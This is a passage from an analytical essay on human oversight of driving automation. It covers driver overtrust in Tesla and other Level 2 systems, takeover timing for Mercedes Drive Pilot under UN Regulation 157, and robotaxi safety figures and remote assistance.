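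Of those who crashed after the class, most realised too late that the car was not going to act. One driver in the group of 16 said he had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a scale of one to seven, compared with 3.8 for the others.

Drivers gave the ratings after the event, which weakens them as evidence. Those who hit the dummy car may have named trust as the reason because they had just crashed, and those who had to intervene had reason to trust the car less afterwards. The setting may also have raised the crash rate. Every driver worked for Volvo, a safety driver was aboard, and two of those who hit the bag had decided not to intervene. People might doubt the car sooner in real traffic.

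Still, half an hour of faultless driving influenced people more than a class that had told them, with examples, that the car would not detect obstacles. Seeing the car fail did not prevent every crash either. In the group of 16, the car had drifted into the next lane a quarter of an hour before it reached the bag. Six drivers let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) also found that about a third of drivers crashed whether or not their hands were on the wheel, but it belongs to the same Volvo research programme and is not clearly independent.

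The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* gives some separate support. Drivers began their first manoeuvre significantly later under partial automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. They were not consistently slower to look at the hazard, so they apparently saw it about as soon but waited to see what the car would do.

### Correcting trust

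If the effect of training fades within half an hour, perhaps the car could correct its driver's trust during the drive. One way is to show the driver what the system is doing and why. Another is to change how control passes to the machine.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators. The aviators juggled several tasks on a computer while a program estimated their workload and could take over some of the tasks. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to hand over a task, and in others the program took it over automatically. Some displays explained the automation's state and reasoning, and others did not.

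The explanations did not reliably raise trust. They increased workload, and the aviators understood the situation better without them. Letting aviators decide for themselves worked better. They then matched their reliance more closely to what the automation could do and spent less effort checking a task they had handed over.

This is discouraging for car makers who hope to fix overtrust with a more detailed display, though a different display might have done better, and results from two dozen pilots at a desk may not apply to motorway traffic. Letting drivers choose when to use the system will not solve Tesla's problem either, because Tesla drivers already turn it on themselves. The trouble comes later, when nothing prompts them to reconsider. A more useful design might show drivers little most of the time and warn them when conditions arise in which the car often fails. The car would have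 to recognise those conditions, which it may not do if its camera cannot see well.

### Names and what owners believe

Drivers learn something about a system's purpose from its name before they have any experience of its performance. In 2019 the IIHS gave about 2,000 US drivers only the names of five systems. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. The survey shows that the name creates a stronger first impression, but not whether that impression lasts through a year of ownership.

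A 2022 IIHS survey of owners found that 42% of regular Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a modest name, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. What a system allows drivers to do seems to affect their beliefs about it at least as much as its name does.

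Two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists said advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, according to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026). Brembo, a brake maker, paid for the survey, and specialists' opinions do not show what owners think. Carscoops reports that Tesla described FSD in a post as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". It also reports that a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night says her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian. She may well be right, but a driver who cannot see properly at night cannot supervise the car then, so the people with most to gain from the system may be the least able to catch its mistakes.

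California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the names misled consumers, but it gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of its licences. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had complied and had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving in 2024.

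### The recall and the courts

NHTSA reached a similar view about expectations by studying crashes. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver's attention.

When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA opened a new inquiry at the same time into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

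The most important court case concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had reached down for a dropped phone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control but not its steering. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

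In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury still put two-thirds of the blame on the driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that blame should take account of what a person can do after a long period of supervising, since an emergency may not leave enough time to regain a grasp of the situation. That argument fits a driver whose car suddenly steers at a barrier better than one who reaches for a phone with his foot on the accelerator. But Tesla had designed a system that a driver could use this way, and had told the public a lot about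 its capabilities, so I think assigning the company a minority share of the blame is defensible.

### The Texas crash of June 2026

The accelerator was again an issue when a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police he had engaged Autopilot, and Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* used that name too. The NTSB's preliminary report in July identified the feature as FSD (Supervised). The shared mistake suggests that people do not clearly distinguish the two products.

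Data from a Tesla involved in a fatal crash in the Katy area showed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* reports that the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and went straight at a junction where traffic has to turn right. The findings support what Tesla had said within days of the crash.

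The crash is therefore a poor example of overtrust, despite what early headlines implied. The driver has said that he passed out, according to *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash* (Campbell, 2026). If so, his beliefs about the car had little to do with the crash. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It could still ask whether a car with cameras and a map should obey a fully pressed accelerator on a residential street. The argument for obeying is that a driver sometimes needs full power to escape danger.

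### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its systems make driving safer when people use them as instructed, with full attention and hands on the wheel. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it and a US average of one per 702,000 miles.

The comparison with the US average is the weaker of the two because it mixes definitions of a crash. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. NHTSA has noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. If the national figure includes all police-reported crashes, counting only those with airbag deployments would shrink Tesla's advantage from about nine times to less than two. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners are not representative of US drivers.

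Comparing Teslas using Autopilot with Teslas not using it removes the problem of definition and much of the difference between cars. Tesla also counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, which addresses the suspicion that crashes go uncounted because the system switches off just before them. But the comparison doesn't account for road type. People have used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. If the motorway crash rate were a third of the rate elsewhere, that alone would cut Autopilot's sixfold advantage to about twofold. Drivers may also switch the system off in bad weather or confusing traffic, which would shift harder miles into the figures for driving without Autopilot. The objection about road type is weaker for FSD, which people also use in towns, but only if Tesla reports each kind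 of road separately.

The systems may still have a real benefit after all these corrections. Tesla could show whether they do by releasing its data on crashes and miles driven for each system, broken down by type of road, weather and driver, so that outsiders could compare crash rates under similar conditions.

Drivers could not use even perfect figures of this kind to judge how far to trust the car, because the figures measure the car and the driver together. In the example above, the car failed every 1,000 miles, but the driver caught 95% of the failures, so one went uncorrected only every 20,000 miles. An owner who took the 20,000-mile figure for the car's own reliability would think the car twenty times more reliable than it is, and might stop the supervision that kept uncorrected failures rare.

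### FSD under review

In March 2026, NHTSA escalated its investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with FSD because the system may fail to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers about it, The Straits Times reports. If FSD loses capability in glare or fog without a warning, drivers have to notice the change themselves. Months of driving without incident on clear days are poor preparation for that, and poor evidence of how the system handles bad visibility. Since October 2025, the agency has also been investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights.

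In July 2026, Tesla was seeking EU-wide approval for FSD. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against it unless Tesla disabled the system's ability to exceed speed limits, Reuters reported. A lower speed would give a driver who had trusted the car too much a little more time to notice its mistake.

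## Mercedes Drive Pilot: handing control back to a driver who was allowed to look away

Drive Pilot is a conditional automation system that Mercedes-Benz offered in Germany from May 2022 and later in two US states. In slow motorway traffic the car did all the driving, and the driver could read or watch a film but had to take over when the car signalled. Mercedes intended Drive Pilot owners to be able to look away, whereas Ford and Tesla drivers who did so were misusing partial automation. Drive Pilot's safety therefore depended on what happened after a takeover request.

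### When the car drove, and what it did if nobody took over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets technical rules for cars that drive themselves along a motorway. It allows self-driving only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but since 2023 an amended version has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. ANSA's *Mercedes* (2021) reported that Drive Pilot was the first system to meet the regulation.

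Mercedes kept Drive Pilot within narrower limits. According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, the launch version worked only in daylight and good weather, behind another vehicle, on about 8,700 miles (14,000 km) of motorway that Mercedes had mapped. WardsAuto reports that the US version was limited to 40 mph (64 km/h) and worked only in California and Nevada. In December 2024 the German authorities approved an update allowing speeds of up to 95 km/h. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the starting price remained €5,950, and cars that already had Drive Pilot got the update free.

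Limits like these make many takeovers foreseeable, such as when the jam clears or the exit approaches. If the car knows about an event in advance, Regulation 157 requires it to request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does nothing. Faults and sudden obstacles allow less notice, and the car itself must brake or swerve to avoid an imminent collision.

A reporter for Good Morning America described Drive Pilot's request to take over as flashing red lights, beeping that grew louder and a tug on the seat belt. Under the regulation, the warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car can begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. It may start braking sooner after a severe fault. Once stopped, the car places an emergency call and unlocks the doors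 for rescuers, according to Autozine's *Mercedes-Benz gecertificeerd voor Level 3 autonoom rijden*. It has duplicate steering, braking and power systems, so one failure does not leave it uncontrollable while it waits for the driver.

The distances below assume that the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this stop.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Further distance to stop | Total |
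|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 metres | 35 metres | 201 metres |
| 95 km/h | 264 metres | 87 metres | 351 metres |
| 130 km/h | 361 metres | 163 metres | 524 metres |

The car keeps steering and avoiding other traffic meanwhile, so if the driver never responds, it should stop on the motorway rather than crash immediately. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz' Claims To Have Level 3 Automated Driving* objected that a car which "just stops in its lane" is not good enough. The objection is fair, since both Ford Mach-Es hit a stationary vehicle in a motorway lane. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous in a traffic jam, where the cars behind are already moving slowly, than at 130 km/h.

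### Hands on the wheel before the driver understands

A takeover has six stages, though they overlap.

1. **Notice.** The driver registers the signal.
2. **Look.** The driver's eyes leave the film or phone and return to the road.
3. **Grasp.** Hands go to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
4. **Understand.** The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car gave up control.
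5. **Decide.** The driver chooses whether to brake, steer or simply carry on.
6. **Stabilise.** The driver's steering and speed settle down.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some measure the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel, and others the time until the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2° or more than 10% of the brake pedal's travel. The time to a deliberate input varies much more between situations than the time to get hands on the wheel, which changes little, perhaps because it is mostly reflex. A driver who has made a deliberate input may still not know what is in the next lane.

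Understanding the traffic seems to take several times longer than taking hold of the wheel. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people video clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Their placements improved as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20. Drivers can avoid a hazard without knowing exactly where every car is, so these figures probably overstate the time they need. But a driver who takes hold of the wheel after two seconds can hardly have a good picture of the traffic.

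Drivers take even longer to steady their steering. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who had been looking away needed about 35 to 40 seconds.

Drivers may not look at the road first when asked to take over. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 41.2% of the time in automated driving, compared with 75.4% in manual driving. When a takeover request came, the share of their gaze on the instruments rose to 40% before it fell again. In Cai and colleagues' own simulator experiment, 34 drivers had no film or game to distract them, but they still spent long periods looking at a tablet that showed the system's status while the car drove itself. A detailed takeover message on the dashboard could therefore delay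 the glance at the road that the driver needs most.

Reaction time is also a poor measure of how well a driver takes over. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) tested several warnings on 40 people in a simulator, half of them wearing earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones. A plain red circle combined with a vibrating seat produced the fastest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres. Drivers manoeuvred more gently when the visual signal and seat vibration indicated where another vehicle was approaching.

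Regulation 157 partly addresses this. When a driver grips the wheel in response to a request, the system may hand over control only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. This check prevents a takeover by someone still looking at a phone, but it can't confirm that the driver understands the situation, as shown by the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

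### How long takeovers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a motorway simulator took to resume control when nothing was urgent. The drivers took over at their own pace, sometimes after watching the road and sometimes while reading. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 129 studies, many of which staged an emergency. Liang and colleagues report results from Melcher and colleagues, who gave drivers ten seconds to take over.

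| Study | Situation | Typical time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and Stanton | No urgency, watching the road | 4.6 seconds (median) | 2.0–25.7 seconds |
| Eriksson and Stanton | No urgency, reading | 6.1 seconds (median) | 3.2–21.0 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixed, often urgent | 2.7 seconds (average of the means) | 0.7–19.8 seconds, between means |
| Melcher and colleagues | Ten seconds allowed | 3.5 seconds (median) | 1.4–6.7 seconds |

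The studies conflict less than they appear to in the table. Drivers respond faster when a collision is coming, and Zhang's team found urgency to be one of the main influences on takeover time. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer partly because they were free to take their time. Their results are a better guide than the urgent experiments to an ordinary Drive Pilot request at the end of a jam. The urgent experiments are more useful for estimating how quickly people can respond when they have to.

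The driver's earlier activity also matters, but its effect depends on whether it occupies the eyes. Zhang and colleagues found slower takeovers after visual tasks and after using a handheld device. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of hazard mattered more than the secondary task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene did. The secondary tasks in that study were a conversation and a memory exercise, which leave the eyes free, so the result does not show that watching a film has little effect. In one experiment in Liang's review, dense traffic raised young drivers' average takeover time from 2.6 to 3.5 seconds, while a phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds.

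The time budget is the time a car gives its driver before it reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues divide it into the time the driver needs to take over and a buffer for what comes next. Across the experiments they compared, takeovers averaged 2.65 seconds and recommended buffers averaged 6 seconds, for a budget of just under nine seconds. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 therefore look reasonable for an average driver. But recommendations in individual studies ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and older people in one study preferred 45 seconds over 15.

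Giving every driver 45 seconds' notice could backfire, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the notice accordingly, so somebody reading would get an earlier request than somebody watching the road. This is promising for exits and roadworks on the map, but it won't help when a sensor fails without warning.

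### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Some drivers take much longer than most to take back control, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to how many will miss a deadline. Suppose two groups of drivers both average 3.5 seconds, but the second group's times are more spread out. Both sets of times follow a lognormal curve, a common model for reaction times, with a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale of 0.3 for the first group and 0.6 for the second.

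| | Less varied group | More varied group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Median | 3.3 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Drivers who take more than ten seconds | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 50 |

The second group has a slightly better median, but about 150 times as many of its drivers miss the deadline. If 10,000 cars each issued one request a day, the first group would leave about one car a day stopped on the motorway, and the second about 200. These numbers are invented, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's sample of only 26 people took more than 25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average usually had a wider spread, so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest ones even more.

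If the driver misses the deadline to take back control, Drive Pilot brings the car to a controlled stop. At least in slow traffic, this is much safer than the collision that often follows a missed deadline in experiments. The system protects less well against a driver who responds too quickly, grabbing the wheel after two seconds and swerving into a car he has not seen. A crew's first reaction to a sudden handover can be violent, as it was on Air France 447. A longer deadline would not stop a driver from reacting the same way, but a calmer early warning might.

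### What simulators leave out

Volunteers in takeover experiments know that they will have to take over. Those in the study by Chu and colleagues, who were aged 18 to 44 and came from a university's volunteer pool, had ten minutes of training that included a practice takeover and an instruction to respond promptly. They then made three 15-minute drives with six takeovers in each, an average of one every two and a half minutes. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster if they have already done so in the same experiment, which suggests that average takeover times from such studies underestimate how long a first takeover takes.

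Owners do get some practice, because Drive Pilot hands back control whenever a jam clears. An owner who commutes through a jam every day may become very good at that kind of takeover but have no experience of one caused by a fault. A system that works at 130 km/h could drive for hours without asking the driver to take over, so its owner would get less practice at either kind.

Because nobody in a simulator can get hurt, volunteers could be slower to respond or more willing to swerve hard. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real-world takeovers reported by four manufacturers, far quicker than most simulator results. But those drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figures don't show how simulators change volunteers' behavior.

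Drivers also rarely fall asleep in short daytime experiments. Regulation 157 doesn't allow the driver to sleep, and it requires the car to check for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. Even so, some people will doze in a warm car with a film on, and a driver who has just woken up will probably be among the slowest to take back control.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

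Drive Pilot did more of the driving than BlueCruise or Autopilot, which, on one influential account, should make its failures harder to handle. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but performed worse and knew less about the situation when it failed. The losses were greatest when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

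Jamieson and Skraaning disputed that the finding applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they varied the degree of automation for licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power station's control room and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that designers of complex systems should not rely on a rule that came mostly from simple tasks.

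Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show one side of the trade-off. It may also have had too few participants to detect the other side, and the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. These criticisms are serious, but they leave open whether the effect occurs in control rooms.

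For cars, I think the laboratory evidence is more relevant than the evidence from control rooms. Much like a volunteer in the simpler experiments, a driver is alone, has almost no training in takeovers, and has only seconds to respond. Nuclear operators work in crews, train for failures and often have minutes to diagnose them. I expect the effect to appear in drivers even if it is absent in control rooms.

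This doesn't make Level 2 preferable, however. Level 2 also selects and carries out actions, so it is already past the point where Onnasch's team found the greatest losses, and it relies on the driver to correct a failure at once. Drive Pilot avoids some of this problem because it must keep the car under control for ten seconds and then stop it, even if the driver doesn't respond.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

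Mercedes launched the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026 without Drive Pilot, which only those two models had offered, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW sold a rival system, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 to mid-2026, Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports. It worked only in Germany and at up to 60 km/h, though BMW Group (2023) advertised that it also worked in the dark. These were the only two Level 3 systems that buyers in Germany could order, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

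The makers' reasons are mainly commercial. Mercedes cited weak demand and high production costs, and it told WardsAuto that getting approval state by state in the US was complex. According to Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains*, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company had been too early and needed to find out what customers wanted. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, writes that Mercedes came to "regret" rushing Level 3. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions changes among Mercedes's suppliers.

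BMW gives a similar explanation. Its Level 3 option cost about €6,000 and was useful only in slow traffic on approved German motorways. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that not every customer would pay for the extra sensors and safety systems. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that development is still continuing.

None of these explanations mentions drivers failing to take over. Companies have little incentive to disclose such a problem, but slow sales are a believable reason to drop an expensive option that most owners could use only in traffic jams.

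Accounts of Mercedes' plans differ. Motor1 reports that Burzer intends to go straight to Level 4, in which the car needs nobody to take over, some time after 2030. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system for 130 km/h, and that in October 2026 Burzer described it as a possible step in the next few years, without giving a date. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* also says that development continues. The evidence for a postponement is therefore stronger than the evidence for a cancellation. General Motors still plans to introduce a Level 3-style, eyes-off system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

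### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

The technical case for skipping Level 3 begins with those ten seconds. As Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* explains, the car must detect that it is reaching its limits, alert the driver and keep driving safely until he responds. A car that can do this reliably, and then stop safely if he doesn't respond, already has much of what Level 4 requires. If it can't, the driver has to take over while he is still working out what is happening.

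Another objection is mode confusion. BMW's 7 Series offered both Personal Pilot L3 and a Level 2 assistant that worked at up to 130 km/h. Both steered the car and let the driver take his hands off the wheel, but only Personal Pilot let him look away. A driver who mistook the assistant for Personal Pilot could start a film at 130 km/h when he was supposed to be watching the road. A driver-monitoring camera would probably catch this, provided it used the right rules for each mode.

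The drawback of skipping Level 3 is that makers are filling the gap with more Level 2, because Level 4 is still years away for private cars. S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects advanced Level 2 systems to become the main form of automation by 2030, with Level 3 a smaller niche. Mercedes' replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights, and US owners will be able to take their hands off the wheel on some motorways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), but it lacks the full backup systems of Level 3. Burzer said in InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel* that "with Level 2 Plus Plus, you are responsible", whereas at Level 3 the responsibility lies with the car and its software. Software cannot pay damages, so the manufacturer bears more of the risk at Level 3 and has a strong incentive to sell Level 2 instead.

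The driver then goes back to monitoring a car that rarely needs him to intervene, which people do badly. Level 3 at least allows for this by letting the driver look away while the system is driving. It has been in use for too short a time, and in too few cars, to show whether it prevents crashes. A Level 2 system that works on more roads could bring more benefit overall if drivers kept watching the road.

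The case for Level 3 is strong in a traffic jam, because the car can wait for a slow driver and a stop in the lane is unlikely to kill anyone. It is much weaker at 130 km/h, where a driver who misses the takeover request could leave a stationary car in front of fast traffic. I think the car should be able to reach the hard shoulder or another safe place by itself before it offers Level 3 at that speed. A carmaker that achieves this would have little reason to require a takeover within ten seconds.

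## Robotaxis and crewless ships: people who help from a control room

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they have to reach a safe stop by themselves. The argument for them is that people supervise automation badly, so perhaps companies should stop giving anyone that job. Neither Volvo's class for drivers nor Uber's paid operator in Tempe solved the problem.

But robotaxi companies still need staff in control rooms to help cars that get stuck, and the developers of crewless ships plan to use them too. These helpers have to understand a scene they have only just begun to look at, rather than stay alert for hours while nothing happens.

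### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties. It weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

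| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even with only three serious crashes, the data imply a true reduction of between about 85% and 99%. There is much less evidence about deaths, because human driving over this distance would have led to only three or four at the US average rate.

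One of Waymo's adjustments slightly favours the company. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the rate for Waymo's cars would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside comparison is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's website quotes the IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", but the IIHS counted the crashes itself.

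Its results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it is based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or fewer would greatly change the result.

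The San Francisco finding is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark, but its figures cover a later period and leave out minor collisions. The estimated human rate is also much higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore change the result there a lot.

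Both comparisons also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. A comparison Waymo made with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). There is no comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

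Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, which makes their crashes look milder. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passenger aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, somebody was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty car, 44% with passengers aboard, and 66% involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. Waymo's injury figures must also look better because of this, but airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is aboard, fell by just as much.

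Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Jang's analysis suggests that the robotaxi is usually the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. The 12-to-100 ratio comes from structured fields in the crash reports, not from the preprint's computer-coded crash descriptions.

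This evidence does not show how safe other companies' robotaxis are, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a direct comparison with human drivers. The figures for human drivers also leave out motorways. Waymo's record, like Tesla's figures, measures the cars together with the people who help them.

### Advice or remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the vehicle over a video link. In remote assistance, a person responds to queries from the vehicle or proposes a path, but does not steer it directly. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, allows only assistance, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla's staff may also drive its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey.

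Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, sent in February 2026, describes how its system works.

1. The car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may need to drive around, and sends a request while it continues to control itself.
2. The request goes to a free agent with a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent studies the scene and sends an answer or a suggested path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.

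The exchange takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. The car often resolves the question before the agent answers. In Waymo's 2024 description of the service, agents use the car's outside cameras and a computer model of the objects around it. They don't follow the trip before the request, so they have to work out what is happening from the screen.

Delay is a strong reason to prefer advice to remote driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction for the company's centres abroad, and 150 milliseconds for those in the US. If somebody abroad drove the car, the picture would be a quarter of a second old, and a command to brake would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 7 metres in that half second, plus the distance it covered while the driver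 reacted. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel about 2 metres during the same delay.

Senator Markey's office argues that the companies' differing delays, which average from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, expose serious risks. That is true of remote driving, which could become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, according to the research the office cites. The argument is much less convincing when an agent is advising a stationary car, because the agent already needs several seconds to look and answer. Misreading the picture is then a greater danger than giving the correct answer a quarter of a second late.

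All seven companies refused to say how often their staff help the cars, but Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the agents were busy and half the cars were on the road, the average car on the road would get help less than 5% of the time. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, said in 2023 that its cars got help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

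A ratio of 43 to one works only if the cars need help at different times. If 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour and each request took 20 seconds to answer, about 17 agents would be busy on average. But if a power cut darkened a city's traffic lights and 1,000 cars there each sent a request every two minutes, those cars alone would keep 167 agents busy. With 70 on duty, the queue would grow until the lights came back.

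After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but that a surge of requests to remote agents for confirmation had created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. An agent who serves many cars is therefore least available when a whole city has the same problem.

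### The Cruise collision

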